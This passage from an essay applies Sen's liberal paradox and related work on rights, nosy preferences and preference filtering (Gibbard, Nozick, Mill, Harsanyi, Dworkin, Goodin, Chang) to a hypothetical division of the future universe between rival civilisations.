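- "Both stop" ranks above "both carry on", because both territories prefer it.

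The original story has only one copy of the book, so Prude can't read it while Lewd has it. Parikh notes that this physical link violates what he calls independence, which holds when each person has a separate world and a self-regarding value system. Vale and Mere have separate worlds, so their conflict comes entirely from their nosy preferences.

The conflict can also arise when one side's aversion is weaker than the other's, if practices can shrink by degrees. Suppose Vale loses *a* points from Mere's practice and Mere loses *b* points from Vale's. If Vale gives up a fraction *p* of its practice and Mere gives up a fraction *q* of its own, Vale gains *aq* − *p* and Mere gains *bp* − *q*. Both gains can be positive only if *ab* is greater than 1, the same threshold that decided whether any division could beat an empty universe. For example, if *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, Vale could stop farming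 altogether and Mere could shut down 40% of its machines. Vale would then gain 0.2 and Mere would gain 0.1, even though Mere cares only half as much about Vale's farms as about its own machines.

### Gibbard's matching case

Sen's cycle needs the Pareto principle to close it. Gibbard (1974), in *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim*, showed that rights can conflict without any help from unanimity. Suppose that Ann and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue one, and that each has the right to choose which to wear. Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to look different from Ann. Writing Ann's shirt first, their rights produce these rankings:

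- White and white beats blue and white, because Ann prefers to match.
- Blue and white beats blue and blue, because Ben prefers to differ.
- Blue and blue beats white and blue, because Ann prefers to match.
- White and blue beats white and white, because Ben prefers to differ.

The last line leads back to the start, so every combination loses to another. Saari and Petron derive a cycle of this kind from a game in which, whatever the two players choose, one of them wants to change.

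Gibbard's result requires more liberty than Sen's. Ann must be decisive about her shirt both when Ben wears white and when he wears blue, which makes two pairs of options, whereas minimal liberalism guarantees her only one. But this is an ordinary amount of liberty, because a right to choose your own shirt normally doesn't depend on what your neighbour wears.

The two cases also depend on different kinds of preference. Vale's value system is additively separable, since its view of its own farms does not depend on Mere's machines. Ann's preferences are not separable, since her ranking of her own shirts reverses when Ben changes his. The same could happen between an old civilisation and its colonies, if the colonies want to follow the old world's fashions and the old world wants to look different from the colonies. Neither side has to dislike anything about how the other lives.

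It is less clear that Gibbard's case is a problem for Ann and Ben themselves. They can get dressed every morning without a social ranking of their shirts, though one of them will be mildly annoyed. The conflict threatens the idea that having a right means having power over a social ranking. Gibbard went on to propose that people should be able to waive their rights in some circumstances. Prude and Lewd are in a worse position because both stand to lose by exercising their rights.

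### How much the theorem rules out

Sen proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions for every possible combination of preferences. It does not follow that liberty always, or even usually, makes people worse off in their own judgment. The Chatterley case has three options, so each person can rank them in six ways without ties, which gives 36 combinations for the two people. Only two of these produce a cycle. One is Sen's. The other is its mirror image, in which Prude would like to read the book but would like even more for Lewd to read it, while Lewd would rather nobody read it but would read it himself to keep it from Prude. In the other 34, a rule can respect both people's rights and every preference they share.

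We can't infer from this count how often real people are in such a position, because people's preferences are not spread evenly over the possible rankings. Sen invented Prude and Lewd, and his proof needs only one such case. Conflicts like theirs will be rare if most people care mainly about their own lives, but could be frequent if hatred between neighbours is common. We can't settle which is true with a proof about all possible preferences.

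Saari and Petron say that a person suffers a "strong negative externality" when somebody else chooses between two options and picks the one she ranks lower, and she ranks at least one other option between them. Prude suffers one when Lewd decides to read, because she ranks "nobody reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last. Lewd suffers one when Prude refuses to read. Saari and Petron prove that in every cycle produced by rights and unanimity, each person suffers at least one strong negative externality, including people who hold no rights themselves. They conclude that Sen's cycles describe dysfunctional societies, in which everybody's choices hurt somebody, and that we might do better to think about the rights of the victims.

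Their proof is sound, but the word "strong" is an overstatement. They measure strength by counting the options ranked between two others, and that number depends on which options are on the list. Someone who barely cares about the difference between two shades of blue would count as having a strong objection once a third shade was ranked between them. Their proposed remedy, which lets people decide only when their choice imposes no strong negative externality, would take away both Lewd's right to read and Prude's right to refuse. Applied to Vale and Mere, it could let each territory veto what the other does at home, which a division was supposed to prevent.

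The theorem also leaves open which condition should give way. Economists normally assume that any reasonable measure of social welfare respects the Pareto principle, according to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2000). Sen instead rejected the principle as a universal rule. In his view, Prude and Lewd's shared preference that she read the book does not by itself make that the better outcome for society. Someone who agrees with him can accept a division in which Vale and Mere both carry on, even though both would be happier if both stopped. Someone who puts unanimity first has to explain who would make them stop, and by what right.

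## Ways out of the paradox: control, contracts and limits on preferences

Some of Sen's critics respond to cases like that of Vale and Mere by holding that a right is only control over part of the world, so it cannot clash with a social ranking. Others would let the two territories make a contract, and still others would limit the preferences that cause the paradox.

### Rights as control over part of the world

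In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objected that Sen had misunderstood rights by treating them as power over a social ranking. On Nozick's account, people fix some features of the world by using their rights as they like, and society may then choose among the options that remain. Once Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, society has nothing left to rank. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that for Nozick these rights exist before any social contract and limit what both governments and individuals may do.

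Economists and philosophers later made this idea precise with game forms. A game form lists the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not the players' preferences. To describe rights, we mark some actions as permissible. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a related version in 1981, treating a right as the power to confine the outcome to a certain set. Sugden (1985) argued in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty, and that Sen's later defence of it fails.

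Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) supported the game-form view with a counterexample about shirts. In this version, Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to look different from Ann. With Ann's shirt listed first, her order from best to worst is white-white, blue-blue, white-blue, blue-white. Ben's is white-blue, blue-white, white-white, blue-blue. They dress at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's tastes, so each picks the shirt whose worst result is less bad, which for both is the white one.

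Ben would have preferred white-blue, which differs from the actual outcome only in the colour of his own shirt. By Sen's condition, society has violated Ben's right, but Ben chose his shirt himself and nobody interfered. If both had been optimists and aimed for their best possible result, Ben would have worn blue, although nobody's preferences had changed. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, conclude that a rule that goes straight from preferences to an outcome describes rights of this kind poorly. They trace the difficulty to a demand for consistency. If Ann owned only a white shirt and Ben knew it, he would wear blue, as Sen's condition requires. Sen applies the same verdict when Ann has two shirts. A planner who picks outcomes might have to be consistent in this way, but two people who each choose their own shirt do not.

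Dividing the future gives people rights of Nozick's kind. A treaty would list what Vale may do in its own galaxy and forbid Mere to interfere, whatever either thinks of the other. Both can use such rights at once, however much they dislike each other. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal*, an essay on the economist James Buchanan, contrasts these with rights to rank outcomes, which would require several dictators at once. The essay also concedes that when people choose separately from their own permitted actions, they may produce an outcome they all like less than another, as Vale and Mere do under the treaty.

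Sen pressed this point, and he also denied that liberty is only a matter of control. In *Liberty and Social Choice* (1983) he considered an unconscious patient whose doctor gives her the treatment she would have chosen. She controls nothing, but the doctor respects her liberty better than one who ignored her wishes would. In *Minimal Liberty* (1992) he used smoking as an example. Whether I can avoid breathing your smoke depends on what you may do, so we cannot decide which actions to permit without considering the results. Game forms describe a set of rights once we have it, but they do not determine which actions should be permitted.

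Pattanaik and Xu, who are sympathetic to game forms, find a further gap in them. An employer may dismiss a Muslim employee for many reasons, but not because she is a Muslim. Only the motive makes the dismissal a violation, so a list of permitted actions that ignores motives cannot express her right. A similar problem would arise between regions. Suppose Vale stops selling metal to Mere. If Vale needs the metal, nobody has a complaint. If Vale wants to punish Mere for the bliss machines, Mere can complain that it is being penalized for how its people live at home. But Vale's people may only want to avoid contributing to the machines, and a treaty that banned every embargo based on disapproval would force them to supply something they abhor.

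Nozick and the game theorists seem right about what most rights are, and their account is the better model for a division. Their argument shows that a division is possible among people with nosy preferences, but it gives no reason to expect those people to like the result.

### Contracts between the prude and the lewd

Prude and Lewd both prefer the outcome in which she reads the book and he does not, so perhaps they should agree on it. Gibbard's version of this idea needs no contract. Under his rule, a person's right lapses if using it would lead, through other people's rights and shared preferences, to an outcome she likes no better than the one she gave up. Starting from "Prude reads", Prude could use her right to move to "nobody reads". Lewd would then use his right to read the book, which is the outcome she likes least, so her right lapses. Lewd keeps his right, because the corresponding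 chain for him leads only to his favourite outcome or back to where he started. This breaks the cycle, and Prude reads the book.

Gibbard proved that rights of this kind are compatible with unanimity whatever people prefer. But any lapse is automatic, so a planner who followed the rule would give Prude the book without asking her, based on what she would probably want if she thought it through.

Other economists let people make the bargain themselves. Bernholz, in *Is a Paretian Liberal Really Impossible?* (1974), was among the first to argue for this. Buchanan, in a paper that circulated in the 1970s and was published in 1996, objected to the idea of society choosing a complete social state. Once society has settled every detail, down to who reads what, no decisions remain for anyone to have a right over. In his view, people should first have authority over their own actions, and can then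 trade if they dislike the result.

Harel and Nitzan (1987) had people exchange the rights themselves. In the Chatterley case this works neatly. Suppose Lewd acquires the right to decide between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", and Prude acquires the right to decide between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads". Lewd puts "Prude reads" above "nobody reads", and Prude puts "nobody reads" above "Lewd reads". That gives

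Prude reads > nobody reads > Lewd reads

which agrees with their shared preference and contains no cycle. The same swap does nothing for Ann and Ben. If each chose the other's shirt, Ann would still be trying to match and Ben would still be trying to differ.

These proposals rely on what economists call the principle of free contract, under which the government should not stop adults from voluntarily agreeing to an exchange that harms nobody else. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, calls the principle widely accepted but ill-defined, because it depends on an account of what makes a choice voluntary. Prude's consent illustrates the difficulty, since she agrees to read a book that disgusts her only because Lewd will otherwise read it.

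One of Sen's objections concerns enforcement. Somebody would have to check that Prude is reading and not merely turning the pages, and that Lewd does not have a copy under his mattress. Sending inspectors into bedrooms for this purpose would be hard to reconcile with liberalism. In a contribution to *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a discussion on the academic blog Crooked Timber, the state orders Lewd to pay Prude a penalty if he picks up the book a week later, and imprisons him if he refuses. Treaties between territories raise the same problem on a larger scale. Mere would have to let Vale's inspectors search its planets for hidden machines, although the purpose of the division was to leave each of them alone.

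Inspectors are necessary because Prude and Lewd are still in their prisoner's dilemma after the bargain. Each can score 3 instead of 2 by cheating while the other complies.

Sen also doubted that people would always offer the contract. Lewd would enjoy Prude's discomfort, but he may think that what she reads is her own business and that he would be wrong to bargain over it. A preference about someone else's life is not always a good enough reason to act on it. If Lewd holds back for this reason, nobody has prevented a trade they both wanted.

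Repeated dealings can make such a contract stable without inspectors, provided that each party can see what the other did last time. If Prude and Lewd face a new novel every month, and each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats, a cheater gains 1 point this month and loses 1 point in every later month. So the contract holds if both are patient enough to value next month at least half as much as this one.

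Vale and Mere have a stronger incentive to keep a treaty under which both stop. If Vale cheated, it would gain 1 point for one round and lose 2 in every later round, so the treaty holds if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But a round lasts until the other side discovers the cheating, which takes about 2.5 million years if the territories are as far apart as the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy. A community that discounted the future by one part in a million each year would value the next round at about 8% of the present one, far below a third.

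Tomasik thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave. Contracts are also easiest to make then, because people can still use them to decide which rights there will be. *Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code* applies the Pareto principle to the choice of a code of rights and to the choices individuals make within it, but not to every outcome the code permits. People would then have to agree that the code is the best one available, even if they dislike some of what their neighbours do under it.

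This reply depends on what the code covers. Suppose Vale and Mere each have ten practices worth 1 point apiece to themselves, and each loses 3 points from one of the other's practices. A code that protects all twenty gives each territory 10 − 3 = 7. A code that protects eighteen and bans the two hated ones gives each 9, so both should vote for the narrower code. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) finds that rights based on a constitution everyone has agreed to can still lead to a version of Sen's paradox. But if the people who wrote the constitution chose the right actions to protect, the conflicts should be rare and the losses small.

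That is a reasonable hope for preferences that people already have when they sign. An agreement offers less protection against preferences they acquire later, such as the concern for Brazilian workers that Pelc's Norwegians developed as they became richer. A constitution for galaxies would have to last much longer than any constitution has so far, and a ban that suits the founders may make no sense to their descendants.

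### Limits on meddlesome preferences

Sen's cycle could not arise if nobody had nosy preferences. In 1975 the economist Julian Blau looked for a weaker requirement. He noticed that Prude and Lewd each care more about the other's decision than about their own, in a sense that depends only on how they rank the options. Prude ranks the two options she has the right to decide between first and second, and the two that Lewd decides between first and third. Her pair lies inside his in her ranking, and she disagrees with him about his pair. Blau called such a preference meddlesome, and Lewd's is meddlesome too.

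When two people are each decisive over one pair, the cycle arises only if both are meddlesome. In the general proof, person 1 has to rank the options in the order *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, which puts her own pair, *x* and *y*, between the two options that person 2 decides between. Likewise, person 2 has to rank *w* and *z* between *x* and *y*. So rights and unanimity are compatible if even one of them cares a little more about her own pair than about the other's.

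Unfortunately this does not extend to three people. Let person 1 decide between *a* and *b*, person 2 between *c* and *d*, and person 3 between *e* and *f*, and suppose they rank the options like this, from best to worst:

- Person 1: *f*, *a*, *d*, *e*, *b*, *c*
- Person 2: *b*, *c*, *f*, *a*, *d*, *e*
- Person 3: *d*, *e*, *b*, *c*, *f*, *a*

Everybody prefers *b* to *c*, *d* to *e* and *f* to *a*. Adding the three rights gives the cycle *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > *e* > *f* > *a*. But nobody is meddlesome in Blau's sense. In person 1's ranking, her own pair is second and fifth, person 2's is third and sixth, and person 3's is first and fourth, so neither of the other pairs encloses hers. A future divided among dozens of communities could have such conflicts even if none of them cared more about a neighbour's affairs than its own.

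A condition on preferences doesn't help when people fail to meet it. Sen's own proposal, in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), leaves preferences as they are but counts only those that people want counted. Suppose Prude would still rather read the book than let Lewd read it, but thinks society should ignore her feelings about his reading and count only her wish not to read it herself. Society then no longer has to follow their shared preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads", because a unanimous claim needs her support. It can rank "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last, which respects both people's rights.

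Sen showed that one such person is enough, however large the society and however nosy everybody else is, because one person's restraint breaks unanimity. This requires much less than Blau's proposal. If Vale decided that its disgust at bliss machines should not count, the shared preference for "both stop" would no longer be a reason to interfere with anyone. Vale would still be disgusted and would still score −2 if both carried on. The proposal works only if somebody sincerely takes this attitude. Sen had ended his 1970 article by suggesting that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices.

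### When Mill's principle agrees with unanimity

John Stuart Mill distinguished a person's interests from her preferences in *On Liberty* (1859), and held that people may do as they please if they do not damage the interests of others. A neighbour who merely disapproves has suffered no such damage. In *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, Green (2019) turns this into a rule that permits a change if every member of some group likes the new situation at least as much as the old one, at least one member likes it more, and nobody outside the group is worse off in terms of their interests. The group may be a single person or the whole community, so the rule permits everything that unanimity would approve, and it seems to permit a great deal more.

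Green proves that under certain conditions it permits nothing more. Three of the conditions concern preferences:

- Preferences rest on interests. If two situations are equally good for everybody else's interests, I prefer the one that is better for mine.
- Nobody is paternalistic. If a situation is at least as good for my interests as another, and everybody else likes it at least as much, then so do I.
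- Preferences are separable in interests. The way I trade off interests within one group does not depend on how well people outside that group are doing.

Separability rules out a common kind of envy. Green's example is a man who is glad when his neighbours become a little richer as long as they are poorer than he is, but wants them to lose money once they are richer than he is.

The theorem also assumes that people agree about how much a change matters to the person it affects. If I think moving from a hovel to a cottage would help you more than moving from a mansion to a palace, everybody else must think so too. Further technical conditions ensure, for instance, that one person's interests can vary while everyone else's stay fixed.

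Under these conditions Green can write each person's preferences as a sum of two parts, one for that person's own interests and one for how much everybody else likes the situation, with no negative weights. If a group makes a change that it likes and that leaves an outsider's interests intact, neither part of the outsider's sum goes down, so she cannot object. With several outsiders the argument takes more work, because their preferences depend on one another. Nobody disapproves of a change that Mill would allow, even though a person's preferences can differ from her interests.

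Without the extra conditions, the two rules can give opposite results for every change. Green imagines four people and a quantity that can go up or down. Two of them want it to rise, although a rise would be bad for them and good for the other two. The other two want it to fall, although a fall would be bad for them and good for the first pair. Any change pleases one pair and serves the interests of the other, so Mill's rule permits every change, while unanimity approves none.

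Prude and Lewd do not satisfy the conditions either. Lewd's interests are presumably the same whether Prude reads the book or nobody does, and Prude would rather nobody did. By the second condition, Lewd should then like "nobody reads" at least as much as "Prude reads", but he ranks it last. Green admits that "nonpaternalism" is an odd name for a condition that a malicious person violates. Vale fails in the same way, since Mere wants to run its machines and they do not affect Vale's interests, yet Vale would rather it didn't. Green's theorem therefore precisely describes the communities for which a division would cause no regret, and it leaves out nearly everybody with a nosy objection to how others live.

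Otherwise, Mill's rule leads in a circle. If neither territory has started, it permits Vale to open its farms, because Mere's interests do not suffer. It then permits Mere to start its machines. Since the whole community may act together, it also permits both to stop, after which Vale may begin again. The rule is still consistent, because a rule about what people may do need not determine which situation is best. But Mill's principle, like Nozick's, does not solve Vale and Mere's problem.

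### Non-interference and disagreement about the facts

Recent theorems raise doubts about whether any central body could rank outcomes liberally, even when people mind their own business. Mariotti and Veneziani (2017), in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, study a principle inspired by Mill, that society should not penalise a person after a change in her situation that affects nobody else. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) restates this as the requirement that society's preferences should not shift when only one person's circumstances change and everyone else is indifferent to the change.

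The ordinary utilitarian rule, which adds up everybody's welfare, violates this principle. Suppose one policy gives Vale 10 and Mere 2, and another gives Vale 6 and Mere 5. Society adopts the first because its total is higher, 12 against 11. Then an accident that affects only Vale lowers its welfare to 7 under the first policy and 5 under the second. The totals are now 9 and 10, so society switches to the second policy. Vale's welfare therefore falls from 10 to 7 because of the accident, and from 7 to 5 because of the switch.

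One response is to always favour whoever is worst off. This protects people whose situation gets worse, and Mariotti and Veneziani had shown that a version of the principle restricted to such cases leads to an egalitarian ranking of this kind. But it can penalise people for doing well. Suppose one policy gives Vale 10 and Mere 2, and a second gives Vale 6 and Mere 5. Society picks the second, which Mere prefers. If Mere's own efforts raise its score to 8 under the first policy and 9 under the second, the lowest score is 8 under the first and 6 under the second, so society picks the first, against Mere's wishes. Mariotti and Veneziani prove that any rule that respects unanimity and avoids every case like this must simply follow one person's preferences.

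This weakens the case for a permanent council that would keep rebalancing the regions. The council could not promise both to respect unanimity and never to penalize a region for a change that concerned nobody else. A division with fixed borders involves no such ranking, so it avoids the problem, but only because it does nothing to help a region that later has bad luck.

Uncertainty causes a similar difficulty. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers a planner who must rank options whose results depend on unknown facts. The people affected may each find many forecasts plausible to different degrees. Under Nakamura's Liberalism condition, when a choice matters to only one person, the planner ranks the options as that person does. If the planner must also follow unanimous preferences about outcomes that involve no uncertainty,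 the planner must give somebody's preferences no weight unless there is at least one forecast that everybody counts among the most plausible.

To see why, suppose that Vale and Mere are each considering a project at home that will be worthwhile only if the expansion of the universe keeps speeding up. Vale puts the chance at 90% and Mere at 20%. A planner who defers to Vale about Vale's project and to Mere about Mere's has to believe both forecasts. Under a division, nobody needs to reconcile them, because each territory acts on its own forecast and bears the consequences. The two disagree about a fact, and neither objects to the other's project, so this argument for division does not depend on anyone's tolerance.

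Disagreement about the facts can also make unanimity a bad guide. In the toy model with 100 regions and aversions of 0.5, an even division gives A and B 25 points each. Suppose instead that each is 80% confident of winning a war for the whole universe. Each then expects 100 × (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 70 points from fighting. Both therefore prefer war, and war is better by the Pareto principle, even though their chances of winning cannot add up to 160%.

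*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls agreements like this "spurious unanimity". Its example is two politicians who reach the same verdict on a policy only because they differ both in what they want and in what they expect. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, wrote that reflecting on the liberal paradox can change how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". Prude and Lewd also agree for clashing reasons, but they don't disagree about the facts, whereas A and B might discover their mistake by comparing forecasts before they fight.

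## Should preferences about other people's lives count?

Suppose a woman in a town of 101 people says prayers at home that her 100 neighbours consider blasphemous. Nobody else can hear them. Praying is worth 40 points of welfare to her, and each neighbour would gain 0.5 points if the town banned the prayers. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare finds 50 points for the ban and 40 against it, so he bans the prayers. If he leaves out the neighbours' nosy preferences, only the woman's 40 points count, and the prayers continue.

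Sen's own solution to the liberal paradox lets people decide which of their preferences should count. These neighbours want all of theirs to count, so the planner needs another reason to ignore their preferences about her life while respecting hers.

The ban wins whenever there are more than 80 neighbours. With a million neighbours, it wins if each gains slightly more than 0.00004 points. A small region in a divided future might have trillions of onlookers, so even faint disapproval could outweigh everything its inhabitants care about. Giving nosy preferences less weight only raises the threshold. If the planner counted them at a hundredth of their strength, the ban would still win with more than 8,000 neighbours. For this reason the law professor Howard Chang, in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, holds that a liberal measure of welfare has to exclude nosy preferences completely.

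The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting all preferences. He conceded that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh the suffering it caused, we ought to satisfy it. But he thought it obvious that no real Nazi had such a strong desire, and that our moral intuitions, which we learn for ordinary life, may mislead us about far-fetched cases. Chang replies that no one's desire has to be extraordinarily strong if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims. He adds that intolerance could also decide ordinary questions, such as whether to restrict immigration.

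### Mill on offence and harm

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people are not injured merely because they object to how their neighbours live. He complains that many people treat any conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves, like the religious bigot who, when accused of ignoring other people's feelings, replies that they ignore his by keeping up their abominable worship. For Mill, a person's feeling for her own opinion and another person's offence at it are no more comparable than an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

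The comparison with the purse assumes that the woman's prayers belong to her, which is what the neighbours dispute. As Green points out, someone who thinks that every preference creates an interest can accept Mill's rule word for word and end up with the ordinary requirement of unanimity. But Mill also has an argument that doesn't rely on ownership. He imagines a mostly Muslim country that bans pork. The ban would not be religious persecution, because no religion requires anyone to eat pork, and the majority's disgust would be sincere. The only objection left is that the public has no business with people's personal tastes. Anyone who rejects that objection has to let other majorities ban what disgusts them too. This matters in practice to people negotiating a division, since they can't know whose disgust will be in the majority a million years later.

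Mill also discussed something close to a division. After mobs drove the Mormons out, they settled in a remote desert, and one writer proposed a campaign to "civilise" them out of polygamy. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, which he said chained half the community, but he denied that people thousands of miles away had the right to stop it because they found it scandalous. This held only if the Mormons left other nations alone, anyone dissatisfied was free to leave, and the people suffering under the bad law had not asked for outside help. Outsiders could still send missionaries.

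These conditions would be hard to meet across galaxies. A call for help from Andromeda would take millions of years to reach us, and the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* would block it. A region that designed its own inhabitants could also make sure none of them wanted to leave. Mill knew that custom had taught many women to accept polygamy, and he still thought their acceptance counted. It is much less clear that such acceptance should count when the people who benefit from it have built it into someone's mind.

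### Leaving out spite and envy

The economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving out a narrower group of preferences, which he called antisocial: sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everybody. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help him hurt someone else out of spite. Chang quotes him as saying that the hostile part of a person's personality "has no claim for a hearing" when we work out what is best for society.

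An example of Sen's supports leaving out sadistic pleasure when we compare societies. In one society, the government takes money from a rich man to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. Suppose each man has the same welfare in both. A theory that looks only at how much welfare people have must rate the two societies as equally good, but if we leave out the poor man's sadistic pleasure, the society with the torture is clearly worse.

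Harsanyi's filter would also deal with rivalry for rank between regions. A community that scores the future by its own holdings minus a rival's has an aversion of 1, and that aversion is pure envy. If a planner leaves it out, the community's score depends only on its own holdings.

The filter does much less about people who disapprove out of kindness. If the woman's neighbours love her and fear for her soul, their 50 points stay in the sum and the planner still bans the prayers. Vale's people may likewise pity the minds in Mere's bliss machines. If planners used this filter, spiteful neighbours would soon describe their spite as concern.

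Some well-meant objections rest on mistakes. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi argues that we should measure welfare by the preferences a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. On this view, a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong medicine prefers the one that works. If the neighbours object only because they think the prayers cause droughts, their preferences no longer count once the planner corrects the error. But if they think the prayers are wicked, they will still object after learning that the prayers don't affect the weather.

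The same paper gives a reason not to treat offence merely as an unpleasant feeling. Harsanyi argues that we want certain things to be true, not just to believe that they are. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and would not be content with a pleasant illusion. If the planner counted only distress, he could settle the matter by hiding the prayers from the neighbours, just as a firewall could hide the bliss machines. On Harsanyi's view, this would spare the neighbours distress without giving them what they want.

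### Leaving out every preference about others

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should have. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, or because he despises black people. Dworkin thought the only defensible form of utilitarianism would count the first reason and ignore the second.

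Dworkin argued that utilitarianism appeals to us because it gives everybody's wishes the same weight, and that external preferences undermine this equality. Suppose two applicants want the same college place, which is worth 10 points to each. One of them has five friends who would each gain a point if she got it. Counting the friends, she wins by 15 to 10 because people like her. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

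Hart (1979), in *Between Utility and Rights*, rejected the argument. The planner in this example counts seven people's wishes once each. Hart argued that leaving out the friends' wishes would be *undercounting*, which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, because counting the friends' wishes looks like double counting only if we have already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

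Hart is right about the counting, but Dworkin reasonably objects that what a person gets shouldn't depend on how popular she is. Without some principle like this, a planner dividing the galaxies would give less space to a way of life that outsiders dislike than to one they like, even if both had the same number of followers and the same needs.

Hart had another objection to basing rights on this complaint. Dworkin protects a liberty when prejudice is likely to tip the vote against it. So the more tolerant a society becomes, the fewer rights its members have, and the argument gives no protection to people living under a tyrant who ignores both votes and welfare. This would be a serious flaw in a treaty for the galaxies, because signatories who happened to like each other would have no reason to write any rights into it, even though their descendants might need them badly.

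We can also protect the woman without filtering anybody's preferences. Hart describes the more natural view that some liberties matter too much to give up for any gain in general welfare, however fairly we measure it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) mentions the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who appeals to the autonomy that people lose when the law enforces other people's morals. Scanlon (1978), in *Rights, Goals and Fairness*, suggests that many rights are a fair way of sharing out control over things that matter to people. On his view, the planner can accept that the neighbours would be better off with a ban and still hold that they have no claim to control what she does at home. He doesn't treat such rights as absolute. In a drought, a limit of one bucket of water per household shares out control fairly, but people should ignore it if the pump-house is on fire.

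Scanlon's view fits a division best, because a division hands out control and leaves everybody's preferences as they are.

### Altruism, justice and torture

Dworkin's filter removes kind preferences along with cruel ones. It excludes a wish that strangers have enough to eat, or that wealth be distributed justly, because both are about what other people have. Harsanyi at first kept altruistic preferences, but he later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

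Dworkin even applied the filter to people who choose to consume less so that others can have more, since their choice depends on a view about others. Chang points out the strange result that a planner who followed Dworkin would see no benefit in environmentalists' satisfaction from recycling, and so would count their efforts as a waste and try to reduce them. Chang also quotes an economist's remark that when Catholics ate fish out of duty, nobody estimating the demand for fish thought of leaving them out.

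Chang would count a moral belief when it shapes the holder's own life and ignore it when she wants it to govern somebody else's. The woman's reason for praying and the neighbours' reason for stopping her are both religious, but only hers counts. Likewise, a community's wish to keep the Sabbath on its own planet would count in full.

People who want no torture anywhere pose a harder problem, because their wish has the same form as the wish for no heresy anywhere. Both wishes would rule something out in every region, and the people who hold them may gain nothing for themselves. If we count the wish about torture because torture is terrible, we are judging the wish by its content, and people who want no heresy will reply that heresy is terrible too.

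We can still reach different verdicts on torture and heresy, because torture has a victim. Suppose a torturer gains 10 points, his victim loses 1,000, and 100 onlookers would gain 0.5 each from a ban. Even if we leave the onlookers out, the victim's loss far outweighs the torturer's gain, but in the case about prayers, leaving them out removes everything in favour of a ban. So we can ignore external preferences without ignoring torture in distant regions, provided that the victims' own suffering still counts.

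This reply assumes agreement about who can be a victim. If the animals on Vale's farms count in the sum, the farms may have to close regardless of how Mere feels about them. If the animals don't count, Mere's concern for them is an external preference, and the filter removes it. Somebody has to settle which beings count before applying the filter, and the communities often disagree about exactly that. The reply also doesn't help environmental philosophers who want civilisation to leave lifeless planets alone, since their objection involves no victim with preferences of its own.

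### Goodin on laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. He distinguished input filters, which exclude certain preferences before they are added up, from output filters, such as rights, which override the result. Dividing the future is an output filter, because each community keeps control of its region no matter how outsiders would vote.

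Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, argues that output filters are not enough, because people's self-respect suffers when public institutions give weight to contempt for them. He would let people hold and even express mean preferences, but he wants official bodies to ignore them, and suggests starting with the rules of debate. Members of the US Congress may not speak disparagingly about any state of the Union, and he thinks similar rules could protect groups of citizens. He admits that legislators could still pass racist laws without giving their real reasons. The rule would then be a polite fiction, but he thinks it would still be worth having, because dignity depends mostly on symbols and gestures.

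This would affect the wording of a treaty between regions, and perhaps how it divides territory. If a treaty gave the bliss machines a distant galaxy and recorded that the other signatories had put them there out of disgust, it would insult their way of life even while protecting it.

Goodin suggests that majorities accept rules that ignore some of their own preferences because the same rules ignore other people's. This gives them no reason to protect a small minority whose restraint they will never need, and he thinks only moral principle can explain why they would. A weak region surrounded by strong ones would be such a minority. He also notes that people partly launder their own preferences when they decide things together, as when they vote for public projects that will bring little benefit until long after their deaths. This helps against selfishness but not against what Goodin calls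 "principled malevolence", since a person who sets her private interests aside may vote against her neighbour's prayers with a clearer conscience.

### Chang's exception for unanimity

Chang wants liberal rights to be compatible with the Pareto principle. He therefore counts external preferences when everybody prefers one outcome to another, and ignores them when somebody would lose. He argues that refusing people something they all want would mean telling them which of their own values to put first.

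This rule handles Forethought's case of the million galaxy owners well. All of them would prefer a future full of happy civilisations to one in which each fills a galaxy with simulations of herself. A planner who never counted external preferences would ignore this shared preference, whereas Chang's planner would act on it because nobody objects.

Two other law professors, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, find such a rule odd. Under Chang's rule, everybody else's external preferences count in favour of a new law that makes everyone better off, even if one man gains only a penny, but they count for nothing in its favour if he loses a penny instead. Chang replies that the difference matters because, in the second case, the man bears a loss, even if a tiny one, so that other people may have things as they like.

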